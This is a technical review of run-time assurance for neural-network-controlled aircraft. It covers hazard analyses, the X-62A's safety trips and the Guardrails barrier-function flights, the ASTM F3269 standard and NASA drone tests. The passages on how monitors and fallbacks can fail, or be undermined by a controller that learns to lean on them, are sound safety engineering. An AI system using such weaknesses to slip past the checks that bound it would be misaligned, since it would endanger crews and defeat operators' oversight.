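| Losses | Injury, aircraft damage or a failed test |
| Hazards | An excessively aggressive manoeuvre, or a departure from the plan |
| Control action | The filter sends a corrected command |
| Unsafe control action | The command takes the aircraft outside the monitor's limits |
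| Causal scenario | The aircraft is in a condition the filter wasn't designed for, such as an unusual angle of attack |
| Requirement | The filter must avoid collisions and airspace violations without exceeding the monitor's limits |

Hobbs and colleagues say this could end the test or harm the pilot or the aircraft. It could also contribute to a collision, because the monitor switches off the filter along with the network. Even with the filter and the monitor both working as designed, the wingman would lose its automatic collision avoidance during an avoidance manoeuvre, and the safety pilot would have to finish the manoeuvre.

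The requirement makes the filter intervene earlier, as an invented example shows. Suppose the filter plans level turns at 4 g, but the monitor's limit is 3 g. Ignoring the time needed to roll into the turn, the aircraft takes 1.8 seconds to move 200 feet sideways at 4 g and 2.1 seconds at 3 g. A filter that respects the limit must therefore start the turn 0.3 seconds earlier. If the aircraft are closing at 100 feet per second, it must intervene about 30 feet further out, which leaves the network less room. The designers would also need some margin below 3 g, but Hobbs and colleagues do not specify how much.

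### Late, needless and unsuitable reversions

The filter can also act too late, either because its clock is out of step with the rest of the system or because its calculation takes too long. Hobbs and colleagues require it to finish within "a portion of the allotted frame rate", but they don't specify the portion. Thomas's template in *STPA Introduction* (2020) is stricter, requiring a controller to provide a command within a stated number of seconds of a stated event. That time limit would also help set the minimum separation.

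Sensor noise can make the envelope protection monitor revert control needlessly when the aircraft is close to a limit. The network and the filter are therefore required to keep the aircraft inside the limits even with noise. This avoids having to make the monitor less sensitive, but it shrinks the usable envelope again.

Reversion is safe only if the pilot is ready to fly. The pilot might have lost sight of the lead, or the network's manoeuvres might be physically stressful even within limits. The corresponding requirement is that pilots assess their health before the flight and end the network's control early if they expect to be impaired. This protection is weak because a pilot who is healthy at take-off can still lose consciousness in a hard turn, as the F-16 student did in 2016.

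McCafferty and Bumgardner, in *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator Test*, found similar problems with a remotely piloted scale model of an Airbus A320. An operator might accidentally switch off the autopilot when nobody was ready to fly. Somebody might also move the throttle lever while the autopilot was in control, leaving it in a position that no longer suited the aircraft when manual control returned. The displays didn't show the lever's position, so the team told operators to note it before engaging the autopilot's guidance mode and to keep away from the lever afterwards.

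The filter can create a hazard even without a reversion. It has no information about jet wash, so it could avoid the lead by steering the wingman into the disturbed air behind the lead. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to prevent this. An uncrewed wingman would need another solution, probably a jet-wash limit in the filter.

### An analysis before a real flight

Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe a hazard analysis that preceded a real flight in July 2023, in which learned agents flew the uncrewed XQ-58A. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, then asked whether the protections around it would still be adequate. If the agent exceeded a limit on speed or altitude, the aircraft would disable the agent, level its wings and nose, hold its speed and give control to a remote pilot.

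The analysis revealed three weaknesses:

- **Command limiters.** These restricted the size of each command but not dangerous combinations of commands. They also took no account of earlier commands, so an agent could set up a growing oscillation without exceeding any individual limit. NASA's floating limiter on the F-15 did respond to a command's history, but it too could miss an oscillation that stayed inside its window.
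- **The automatic disable function.** The team couldn't easily change its altitude and airspeed limits, so they couldn't test it without flying to the real limits. With an adjustable limit, they could have set a temporary floor thousands of feet higher and descended through that.
- **The pilot's display.** The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the agent wasn't always in control when it was.

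McCafferty and Bumgardner found nearly the same display problem on their scale model, where an indicator showed that the guidance system was healthy but not whether it was in control. Its presence on two such different aircraft suggests that the problem may be common. It matters whenever control reverts to a human, because a pilot who thinks the software is still flying may not take over.

Bowers and Thomas judged the protections "effective but imperfect". Because the design was already fixed, the team had to handle some problems with test procedures that they found heavy-handed. Their experience supports Hobbs and colleagues' decision to do the analysis before building the system.

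### What simulation can miss

Simulation is good at finding conditions in which a network performs badly, as NASA's SYSAI did for taxiing, but it can only find problems that involve something the simulator models. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' scenarios, the receiving software reads a speed command in feet per second as knots, so a command of 500 would be read as a speed about 69% higher than intended. If the simulator uses the same units throughout, every run could pass. Simulation could also overlook a missing pilot display or clocks that drift apart only on the real aircraft.

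In another scenario, somebody switches the filter off and then switches it back on when the wingman is already too close to the lead. The filter may then have no safe command to give. Simulated runs that always start with the filter on would never reach this situation. The cockpit interface must check the separation and warn the crew before they switch the filter back on.

STPA still needs simulation and testing to supply the numbers. For example, it can identify a late command as dangerous but doesn't show how late is too late. McCafferty and Bumgardner add that STPA can't establish whether engineers built the system correctly.

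### Probabilities and completeness

STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. Leveson and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random, so a failure rate for them has little meaning. They also cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected a cell to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

This is a good reason to distrust some estimates, but not to do without them. Sensors and radio links fail at rates that engineers can measure, and an official who accepts a risk needs some idea of how likely it is. Hobbs and colleagues recognise part of this need when they say designers should set acceptable rates for missed interventions and false alarms.

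The analysis also can't prove that its list of hazards is complete. McCafferty and Bumgardner began with five hazards and added two in later rounds. They identified 73 unsafe control actions from 33 commands. Leveson and Thomas, who are promoting their own method, report that in comparisons STPA found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. McCafferty and Bumgardner, who are flight testers, agree that it is likely to find more risks, but say it takes significantly longer than the usual test hazard analysis.

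Hobbs and colleagues' published tables contain 86 numbered requirements, 42 of them about messages from the lead to the wingman. The tables fully cover only seven of the 17 signals inside the wingman. One of the other ten shows the crew whether the filter is active, intervening or faulty. The XQ-58A's display problem suggests that this signal deserves a full analysis.

The requirements also need checking against each other. One requires a faulty network to output a default value. Another requires the filter to use the network's last command if it receives nothing from the network. Unless the default value is labelled, the filter will treat it as a real command, and the second rule will never apply. Hobbs and colleagues describe the requirements as a work in progress, so later versions may resolve this.

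### Later work on the controller

There seems to be no published report of the Have Leash network flying, so the predicted hazards can't be compared with flight results. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) continued the certification work, using structured safety arguments to relate a neural-network controller with run-time assurance to the military airworthiness handbook. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft With Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues) presented a filter that handles both of Have Leash's protection tasks at once, and tested it in simulation. A filter that enforces airspace boundaries has since flown on an F-16, but it supervised a human pilot rather than a neural network.

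## Limits enforced in flight on the X-62A test aircraft

This filter was flown on the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like a different aircraft. It was one of the two aircraft that Hobbs and colleagues considered for Have Leash. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has used it for more than two decades. According to Edwards Air Force Base, almost a thousand students and staff have used it to practise testing aircraft with dangerously poor handling. After an upgrade in 2022, learned software could fly it too.

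Engineers have flown two safety systems on the X-62A. The original switches off experimental software near a limit. A newer one, Guardrails, blends the operator's commands with those of a safe manoeuvre, so the operator keeps partial control.

### The safety trips

The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, reports that the original system dates from the late 1990s and monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The aircraft then handles like an ordinary F-16. The limits allow only part of what an F-16 can do, which leaves the pilot room to recover.

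The aircraft takes a moment to recover after a trip. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, says that just after a trip "things still look like they're going bad". NASA's simulated F-15 hardover also worsened before it improved. The margin outside the trip limits therefore has to be at least as large as the worst overshoot.

The safety pilot sits in the rear cockpit with what FlightGlobal describes as full pilot-in-command functions, and can also disengage the software by hand. Calspan's *VISTA In-Flight Simulator* (2005), a brochure from the company that supports the aircraft, states that the automatic monitor has four redundant channels. It also states that, because the simulation system isn't critical to flight safety, engineers can change its software quickly without extensive verification, a claim that became important for AI.

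The X-62A's in-flight limits are similar to Costello and Xu's idea, but were in use long before they proposed it. The team that prepared the aircraft for learned software left its safety trips unchanged, which Gray calls "hugely important". He says every test flight has been low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He is judging his own school's aircraft, but the fallback is unusually strong because the aircraft is a well-known fighter with a trained pilot already on board.

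### From simulated dogfights to real ones

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme began in 2019 and used dogfighting as a test problem for combat autonomy. In its simulated AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot. The runner-up, described in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course five wins to none. These scores are weak evidence of safety because, as The Washington Times (2024) notes, the agent in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

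DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small-scale aircraft next. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), using the X-62A let the programme skip that stage and save a year or more. In December 2022, agents from four developers flew the aircraft against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons and from varied starting conditions. The team had no major problems but found some differences from the simulator, though DARPA doesn't specify those differences.

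By September 2023 the programme had made 21 flights. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over that period, or nearly 5,000 per flight. The Test Pilot School's commandant told reporters that engineers could load changes while the aircraft waited to take off, and that crews switched between versions of an agent in the air (Defense One, *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*, 2024). Under NAVAIR's manual, every software change would need a new or revised clearance. The programme could change the X-62A's software faster because the aircraft's safety rests mainly on the trips, which did not change.

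The Air Force calls the changed software flight-critical, while Calspan's brochure says the simulation system is not critical to flight safety. Both descriptions can be true if the software steers the aircraft but can't stop a safety trip from working. That separation has to be verified because the rest of the argument depends on it.

In September 2023 an agent flew the X-62A against a piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, covering 2,000 feet takes about 1.1 seconds. A limit on g or angle of attack does not prevent a collision. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team also trained and tested the agents for compliance with collision-avoidance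 and combat training rules.

Officials would not say who won, but they did say that the pilots never used the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, though it covers only the dogfights and the pilots' own switch. An authority would want the number of automatic trips over all 21 flights, because an agent that stays inside the limits by itself is much better than one that the trips keep stopping, and the pilots' switch would be unused in both cases.

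### Flights in 2026

The Air Force Test Center describes two programmes that used the X-62A in April 2026. In one, HAVE HEAT, an agent steered the aircraft towards a real target using live infrared data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Real sensor data introduces a kind of error that is absent with a simulated target, and a wrong track could send the aircraft to the wrong place without breaking any airframe limit.

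HAVE HOLIDAYS put another company's agent on the aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep an autonomous vehicle within limits set by its users. According to The Aviationist (2026), Lockheed Martin has also tested missile-evasion software on the X-62A, again with pilots aboard who could disengage it. Further upgrades will add a radar and more computing power.

Similar work has started on more conventional aircraft. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports flight tests of F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit called VENOM, with a human on the loop. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) also described these tests as recent in July 2026. The X-62A is still used for early experiments, while VENOM tests autonomy in operational conditions.

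### Limiting the approach to a limit

A safety trip ends the experiment when the aircraft gets near a limit, while a control barrier function restricts how fast the aircraft may approach that limit.

Let h(x) be a quantity that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge, where x is the state of the aircraft. To stay inside, h must not be falling when it reaches zero. A rule that applied only at the edge would let the aircraft arrive there at full speed, when it might be too late to stop. The usual rule therefore applies everywhere:

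dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. If the aircraft uses all the freedom the rule gives it, h shrinks as

h(t) = h(0) · e^(−αt)

which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. Any other path that obeys the rule stays above this curve.

In the version that Hobbs and colleagues planned for Have Leash, a computer then looks for the command u that minimises

|u − u_operator|²

while obeying the rule for every limit. If the operator's command already obeys, the computer passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it picks the nearest command that does.

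For an altitude floor, h is the height above the floor. Suppose for now that the operator commands vertical speed directly and the aircraft responds at once. The permitted descent is then α times the height. With α = 0.1 per second:

| Height above the floor | Fastest permitted descent | Result if the operator asks for 60 ft/s down |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft | 100 ft/s | 60 ft/s down |
| 600 ft | 60 ft/s | 60 ft/s down |
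| 200 ft | 20 ft/s | 20 ft/s down |
| 50 ft | 5 ft/s | 5 ft/s down |
| 0 ft | 0 | Level flight |
| 50 ft below | None | 5 ft/s up |

An operator who descends as fast as the rule allows takes 16 seconds to get from 1,000 feet to 200, and another 16 to get to 40. The rule never restricts a climb. The last row shows that if a gust pushes the aircraft through the floor, the same rule brings it back.

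### Limited control power and delay

Pilots can't command vertical speed directly. Pulling the stick commands more g, which bends the flight path upwards after a short delay, and the aircraft can pull only a limited amount of g.

With α = 1 per second, the rule permits a descent of 200 ft/s at 200 feet above the floor. If the aircraft is limited to 4 g, about 3 g is left to stop the descent after supporting the aircraft's weight. Stopping then takes 207 feet, and a half-second delay adds another 100. An aircraft descending at the permitted rate would therefore end up 107 feet below the floor, and no command within the 4 g limit could keep it above.

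Setting α back to 0.1 seems to fix this. At 200 feet, an aircraft descending at the permitted 20 ft/s needs only about 12 feet to stop its descent, including the delay. But that assumes level wings. In a 75° bank, most of the lift points sideways, so even at 4 g the aircraft has only about 0.035 g left to stop a descent. At 300 feet, stopping a descent at the permitted 30 ft/s in that bank would take about 410 feet. Rolling level first would shorten this, but the aircraft may be banking to avoid a boundary.

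The quantity h must therefore include more than height. Engineers need a version for which a workable command always exists, and finding one amounts to finding the recoverable set. This set is hard to calculate in advance for an aircraft with many state variables.

### How Guardrails works

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a way round this, published in March 2026. Their system calculates the margin during flight:

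1. From the current state, it simulates a backup manoeuvre for a fixed number of seconds.
2. It records the smallest distance to any limit along the simulated path.
3. It checks how safely the manoeuvre ends.
4. The smaller of these two results is the margin, h_I.

A positive margin means that the backup manoeuvre would still work if it started now.

The closest-command method would next need to know how h_I changes with every variable in the aircraft's state. Because h_I depends on a whole simulated path, this takes a lot of computing, and Guardrails avoids it by blending. The backup's share of the command is λ and the operator's share is 1 − λ, where

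λ = e^(−β · h_I) while h_I is positive, and 1 otherwise

The constant β sets how early the backup starts to matter. For example, if β makes λ equal to 0.5 at a margin of 200 feet, λ is 0.125 at 600 feet and 0.71 at 100 feet. Guardrails relies on the theory of control barrier functions for its safe region, but it doesn't search for the command closest to the operator's.

The backup is a level 180° turn away from a boundary. Its radius is V²/(g · tan φ), where V is the airspeed, g is the acceleration of gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 600 ft/s and 60° of bank, the radius is about 6,500 feet. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary therefore needs more than a mile to turn, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the bank.

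When the primary controller and the backup command opposite turns, blending can still cancel them out, as Jäger and colleagues warn of blending in general. In Guardrails the cancellation is temporary, because the backup's share of the command grows as the aircraft nears the limit and the margin shrinks. At zero margin, the last point from which the backup can turn away in time, it flies alone. The cancellation therefore uses up space, but the safety proof still holds if the simulation matches the real aircraft.

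The proof also requires the backup commands to change smoothly with the aircraft's state. Guardrails turns the aircraft left or right, whichever turn is shorter, so when the aircraft is heading straight at a boundary, a tiny change in heading could reverse the choice. Singletary and colleagues do not give the exact implementation. A reviewer would want to confirm that the direction stays fixed once the turn has started.

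### The September 2024 flights

The X-62A flew 14 Guardrails test points in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. Singletary and colleagues believe this was the first use of a control strategy based on barrier functions on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. In every test described in detail, the pilot followed instructions to push against the limits.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
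|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 4 g | Pulled hard for much more than 4 g | Measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g |
| Altitude of 18,700 to 22,700 ft | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then to push through the floor | Stayed inside, with mild bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | Turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
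| Geofence and floor | Approached both at once, nose about 5° down | Banked to about 60° and pulled up; the pilot then took over |
| Geofence, altitude and g | Attacked the limits repeatedly, in one test for 10 minutes | Kept to the position limits, with slight g overshoots |

Singletary and colleagues report 100% success, evidently without counting small violations of the g limit as failures. The violations happened because Guardrails limited the commanded g, but the aircraft briefly overshot the command, which the simple model of its response did not include. A lower command limit would fix this. If the largest overshoot were 0.3 g, for example, a command limit of 3.7 g would keep the aircraft from exceeding 4 g.

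The bouncing shows a drawback of blending. Suppose the pilot commands 0.5 g near the floor while the backup commands 1.5 g. At λ = 0.5, the combined command is 1 g, which holds level flight. If the aircraft sinks a little, the backup gains influence and lifts it, but as it rises the pilot regains influence and it sinks again. With a delay in the response, the aircraft overshoots in both directions. Jäger and colleagues also object that blending can create an equilibrium that neither controller has by itself, as it does here. A steeper increase in λ would reduce the bouncing, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control near the limit.

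The guardrails also activated relatively far from the floor, so the pilot lost some usable airspace. The team used pilots' comments on how the manoeuvres felt to tune the backup, but the paper has no formal handling ratings like those from NASA's adaptive-control flights. Such ratings would show whether the bouncing is a nuisance or a risk.

The combined tests are the most valuable because limits can conflict. In one, Guardrails banked the aircraft to 75°, where a level turn takes 3.9 g. That left almost no margin below the 4 g limit for pulling up from the altitude floor. The aircraft still stayed within its limits while the pilot was trying to roll it the wrong way.

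The model's omissions may matter more than the overshoots. The model does not include wind, so a 50-knot tailwind during a quarter-turn at 600 ft/s and 60° of bank would carry the aircraft about 1,400 feet further towards the boundary than predicted. Guardrails would react to the drift because it keeps recalculating from the measured position, but it would start with too little room. The model also treats airspeed as constant, although the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

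Fourteen successes are also a small number. A system that failed in 19% of encounters would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 14 random ones without a failure. These encounters weren't random, because the pilot was attacking the limits on purpose, so they are stronger evidence than ordinary flying would be. Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology, so independent tests would help.

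### What a human operator leaves untested

The paper's introduction presents Guardrails as a supervisor for both AI and human operators, but a human pilot was the operator in all these flights. In theory, it hardly matters which is operating the aircraft, because the proof covers any commands, however dangerous, that vary smoothly with the aircraft's state.

Some learned controllers don't meet that condition. A network that chooses from a fixed list of commands jumps from one to another, and even a continuous network can change its output sharply. A network can also reverse its command many times a second, which a pilot can't do. The simple model of the aircraft's response may be least accurate for such fast reversals.

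Pilots and networks may also react differently to having their commands weakened. A pilot knows that Guardrails is active and can feel the aircraft resist, but a network trained without Guardrails has never had its commands weakened. It might issue stronger and stronger commands as the aircraft fails to respond, which could make the bouncing at the floor worse. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can include run-time assurance during training. That would probably help, although the network could then learn to rely on it, for instance by flying hard at a boundary because the run-time assurance had always turned the aircraft away.

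Airspeed is another gap, because Guardrails controls roll rate and g but not the throttle. An agent that controlled the throttle could slow the aircraft until it could no longer make a 4 g turn, without coming near any limit that Guardrails enforces.

The HAVE HOLIDAYS programme may have come closer to testing some of this, since it combined a new agent with new safety rules, but the Air Force release gives no results for the rules. A more direct test would repeat the 2024 flights with an agent trained to cross the limits, much as Collins and Boeing flew a deliberately defective network.

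### Clearing a switch or a blend

| | Switch (safety trips) | Closest-command filter | Blend (Guardrails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the operator's command | Cuts it off | Changes it as little as possible | Mixes it with the backup |
| In control afterwards | Safety pilot | Operator, within the limits | Operator, with a reduced share |
| Hardest part to verify | Recovery from every state where a trip can happen | That an acceptable command always exists | Operator and backup acting together |
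| Likely weakness | Needless or late trips | No solution in a tight spot | Bouncing and early intervention |

The case for clearing the aircraft is simpler with the switch, because engineers can test the recovery by itself, starting from the worst states the software could have caused.

With a blend, the untrusted software still has some influence whenever the margin is above zero. The proof shows only that the simplified model stays inside the limits. It doesn't cover bouncing, comfort or loss of speed, which depend on who or what is flying. A new agent would therefore need new tests of how it behaves near the limits, even though the proof wouldn't change. This removes some of the advantage of not having to understand the untrusted software.

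Switching also has a much longer record than Guardrails, which has been used on five flights. The X-62A's trips have been in use for about 30 years, according to the Air Force Test Center's *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program, expanding boundaries in flight testing*. Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, credits Auto GCAS, another switching system, with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft.

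The blend is better than a switch at letting a mission continue. It held the X-62A along a boundary for long periods and gave control back when the pilot turned away, without a separate rule for doing so. A switch in the same place would have ended each test at the first attack on the boundary, or handed control back and forth. The blend can also prevent unnecessary use of the switch. One aim of the g-limit test was to prevent safety trips, which would have disengaged everything.

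The X-62A's existing arrangement, with a blend inside and a switch outside, is probably the sensible one. An authority could give the blend no credit in the safety case and treat it as a way to make the switch trip less often. An error in the blend's model would then cause more trips, which engineers could count, without reducing the protection against an accident.

This works only with a pilot aboard to take over. The Air Force wants to apply the lessons from ACE to uncrewed aircraft that will fly alongside fighters, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said of human supervisors in combat that "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". An uncrewed aircraft needs an automatic manoeuvre to take over in place of the pilot. The level turn from Guardrails is a reasonable candidate, since it has flown on a full-size fighter and a computer can check in advance whether there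 is room for it. It would first have to work from the states in which the trips occur, including when the aircraft is slow, steeply banked or upside down, but the published version assumes that the aircraft is upright.

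## The ASTM standard for run-time assurance and NASA's drone tests

The X-62A's safety trips suit one aircraft with a pilot aboard, but a company seeking civil approval for an uncrewed aircraft needs a method that designers and regulators can share. ASTM International, which publishes voluntary technical standards, offers one in F3269, first issued in 2017 and revised in 2021.

### What F3269 asks of a developer

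The 2021 edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* covers any "complex function" that engineers can't certify in the usual way. This can be a neural network, a car part with a long service record, or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable.

Four trusted components surround the complex function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one recovery function to fall back on. The input manager is the main addition to the Simplex arrangement. It checks incoming data, for example by comparing independent measurements, and passes on only what it has validated. If satellite navigation reports a 50-metre jump in a tenth of a second while the inertial sensors show steady flight at 20 m/s, at least one of them is wrong.

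The Navy's refuelling proposal would have trouble meeting the standard's requirements for this component, because trusted components can't use unassured data directly and the drogue's position comes from the neural network.

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of limit. The aircraft must never cross a predefined bound, and doing so counts as a failure of the run-time assurance system. The monitor acts earlier, when the aircraft reaches a trigger threshold inside the bound. In the braking example, the limit line is the bound, and the threshold is 2.4 m plus the margin before it. The X-62A's small overshoots past 4 g would count as failures if 4 g were a predefined bound, but not if it were a threshold inside a higher bound.

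The standard leaves the numbers to the developer, who works through three steps:

1. Use the standard to write requirements for the run-time assurance system.
2. Put them in the specification of the "larger system" that contains it, such as the aircraft.
3. Verify and validate them as part of that specification.

For example, the standard's general requirement to deal with timing and delay could become one that a test team can measure, such as that braking must start within 0.2 seconds of the monitor's check.

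### Coverage and assurance level

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the thinking behind the second edition of the standard, which they helped to write. At every operating point, the developer needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the developer must add it or forbid the complex function from operating there.

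The result is a clearance envelope, though it isn't called one. Suppose a drone's monitor works up to 25 m/s, but engineers have tested the fallback only between 5 and 20 m/s. The learned function may then operate only between 5 and 20 m/s, even if it flies well at 22 m/s.

The monitor, the switch and the fallback are the trusted components, and each must meet the assurance level that the complex function's task requires, up to Level A, the strictest. The developer therefore saves work only if these components are much simpler than the function they guard.

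The required level also depends on where the aircraft flies. In an example from the German Aerospace Center, a cargo drone flies over unpopulated land, where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone. If it crosses its geofence, the system ends the flight before the drone can reach a populated area.

### Choosing between fallbacks

One fallback rarely suits every emergency. Hovering can keep a drone from hitting a building, but it doesn't help when the battery is nearly empty. F3269 therefore allows several monitors, each able to recommend its own fallback. The safety monitor must choose one of these using a clear order of priority.

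The standard does not prescribe that order. The 2017 edition advised developers to consider the state of the aircraft, the likely outcome of each fallback and the time each one needs. Nagarajan and colleagues say how to choose between competing monitors and fallbacks needs more research. In one of their examples, an automatic recovery function takes over from a machine-learning autopilot, and the pilot is a second backup.

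### What changed in 2021

| | 2017 edition | 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Uncrewed | Designed for uncrewed aircraft, but may also suit crewed ones |
| What the standard protects | The aircraft | Any "larger system", such as an aircraft or its engine |
| What the monitor watches | The aircraft's state | The larger system, the complex function or both |
| Role of a human | Possible part of the recovery | Can be the complex function or the fallback |

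The revision is also meant to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This approach is more flexible than NAVAIR's rule on software changes and closer to how the X-62A programme worked.

The 2021 edition appears to be the latest, and ASTM lists it as active.

### NASA's conditions for the protective layer

A monitor can itself cause accidents, as the hazard analysis of the formation-flying network showed. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) therefore recommends that developers look for hazards the monitor introduces and include them in the safety analysis of the whole system. The report is NASA's preliminary advice to regulators and standards committees, so it isn't binding.

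Brat and Pai want the protective layer to be simpler than the function it guards and to do nothing harmful or unintended. Its assurance must match the worst outcome it is meant to prevent. They also recommend that:

- whatever makes the guarded function fail must not disable the monitor or the fallback
- the fallback must be safe from any state in which the monitor might call on it
- switching must not make the aircraft unstable

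The second recommendation is demanding because the F-15's conventional control laws would have had to meet it for every position the adaptive controller might have left the control surfaces in.

NASA's advice differs from F3269 on how much evidence the guarded function needs. The standard is meant for functions that haven't gone through normal development assurance, although it warns against using run-time assurance to make up for poor design. Brat and Pai say the usual obligations still apply to the guarded function, because its interactions with the protective layer could create new hazards. If regulators took that literally, many neural networks would still have no route to approval, since the usual methods don't work for them.

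### A cheap autopilot with a trusted monitor

Hook, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Certification strategies using run-time safety assurance for part 23 autopilot systems*, make the economic case for relaxing the certification requirements for the guarded function. Small private aircraft in the United States had more than 300 fatal accidents a year between 2001 and 2010, and loss of control causes over 40% of such accidents. Even a simple autopilot could prevent some of them, but installing one in a four-seat Cessna cost $20,000 to $25,000, sometimes more than the aircraft was worth.

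Hook and colleagues blame the price on certification. They propose an uncertified autopilot with a certified monitor that returns control to the pilot. Their safety argument has four parts:

1. The pilot is trained and responsible for the safety of the flight.
2. Only the pilot can engage the autopilot, and the pilot can disengage it at any time.
3. The autopilot can't operate when the aircraft is in an unsafe state.
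4. If the aircraft is heading towards an unsafe state, the monitor disengages the autopilot early enough for the pilot to recover.

Most of the evidence concerns the monitor, the aircraft and the pilot. The autopilot needs less evidence, though Hook and colleagues still want some that it works under defined conditions. The fourth part is the weakest because it requires the pilot to notice the handover and react in time.

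An early trial on a small drone confirmed this problem. The team gave the autopilot deliberately unreliable position data, and a monitor switched control to a human pilot when the position changed too much between readings. The monitor switched several times in each flight, and at times it was unclear who was flying. Hook and colleagues concluded that the pilot needs a prompt and forceful alert.

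### When the failure rates multiply

Hook and colleagues give no failure rates, but an invented example shows how their argument could work. Suppose the autopilot issues a dangerous command once every 1,000 flight hours, and the protective layer misses one in 10,000 of these commands. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once every 10 million flight hours.

This would greatly reduce the testing. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a team would need to fly the complete system for about 30 million hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft 3,400 years. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 failure-free hours for the autopilot and 30,000 representative trials of the protective layer without a miss. Engineers can run most of those trials in a simulator.

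But the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Let f be the autopilot's rate of dangerous commands, m the share of them that the layer misses in normal operation, and c the share whose cause also disables the layer. The rate of unprotected dangerous commands is then

f · [c + (1 − c) · m]

A satellite navigation error that misleads both the autopilot and the monitor would contribute to c. With the same values of f and m as before:

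| Share of dangerous commands with a shared cause (c) | Average time between unprotected dangerous commands |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 million hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 910,000 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 99,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 hours |

If just 1% of dangerous commands have a shared cause, the system's failure rate is about 100 times higher than the rate calculated by simple multiplication. Reducing the monitor's misses from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 would lower the total rate by less than 1%, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from the shared cause.

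Flight testing can't easily show that c is small either. To be 95% confident that c is below one in 10,000, a team would have to see about 30,000 dangerous commands without finding a shared cause. If one dangerous command occurs every 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the complete system would take. A simulator can produce failures faster, but only the kinds that somebody has put into it. The evidence for independence therefore has to come mainly from the design, such as the use of separate sensors, power supplies and computers.

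The calculation also supports NASA's other conditions. If the layer takes control needlessly once every 1,000 hours, and one in 10,000 of these reversions ends badly, they add as much danger as the layer lets through when c is zero. Halving the autopilot's failure rate doubles all the times in the table, so evidence about the guarded function is still valuable.

The assumed miss rate of one in 10,000 may also be too optimistic when the fallback is a surprised pilot. If pilots failed to recover the aircraft in one of every 100 handovers, an unrecovered failure would occur about once every 100,000 hours, even with a perfect monitor and no shared causes of failure.

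### The Langley drone flights

NASA's Langley Research Center tested a protective layer with several ranked fallbacks on an eight-rotor drone. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, reports two sets of flights. In the first 61 flights, between August 2021 and July 2022, the system only recorded what it would have done. In the next 54, up to October 2023, it could command the drone's commercial autopilot.

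The layer ran on separate computers and watched for the following hazards:

| Hazard | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Poor satellite navigation | Failure limits of 6 satellites and 10 m of position uncertainty | Land immediately |
| Low battery | Less than 200 seconds of flight left | Land immediately |
| Leaving the permitted area | Predicted crash path after a total power loss crosses the boundary | Land immediately |
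| Lost radio link to the pilot | Control signal below its minimum | Fly to an assigned landing point |
| Obstacle | Less than 50 feet away | Hover |
| Loss of control | Combined estimate of likelihood and harm | Continue, fly to an assigned landing point or land immediately |

If several hazards occurred together, the system gave the highest priority to landing immediately, then to flying to the assigned landing point, then to hovering. Before sending a command, it checked that the autopilot could carry it out. For example, the system could not order a hover without healthy navigation, but it could always order an immediate landing.

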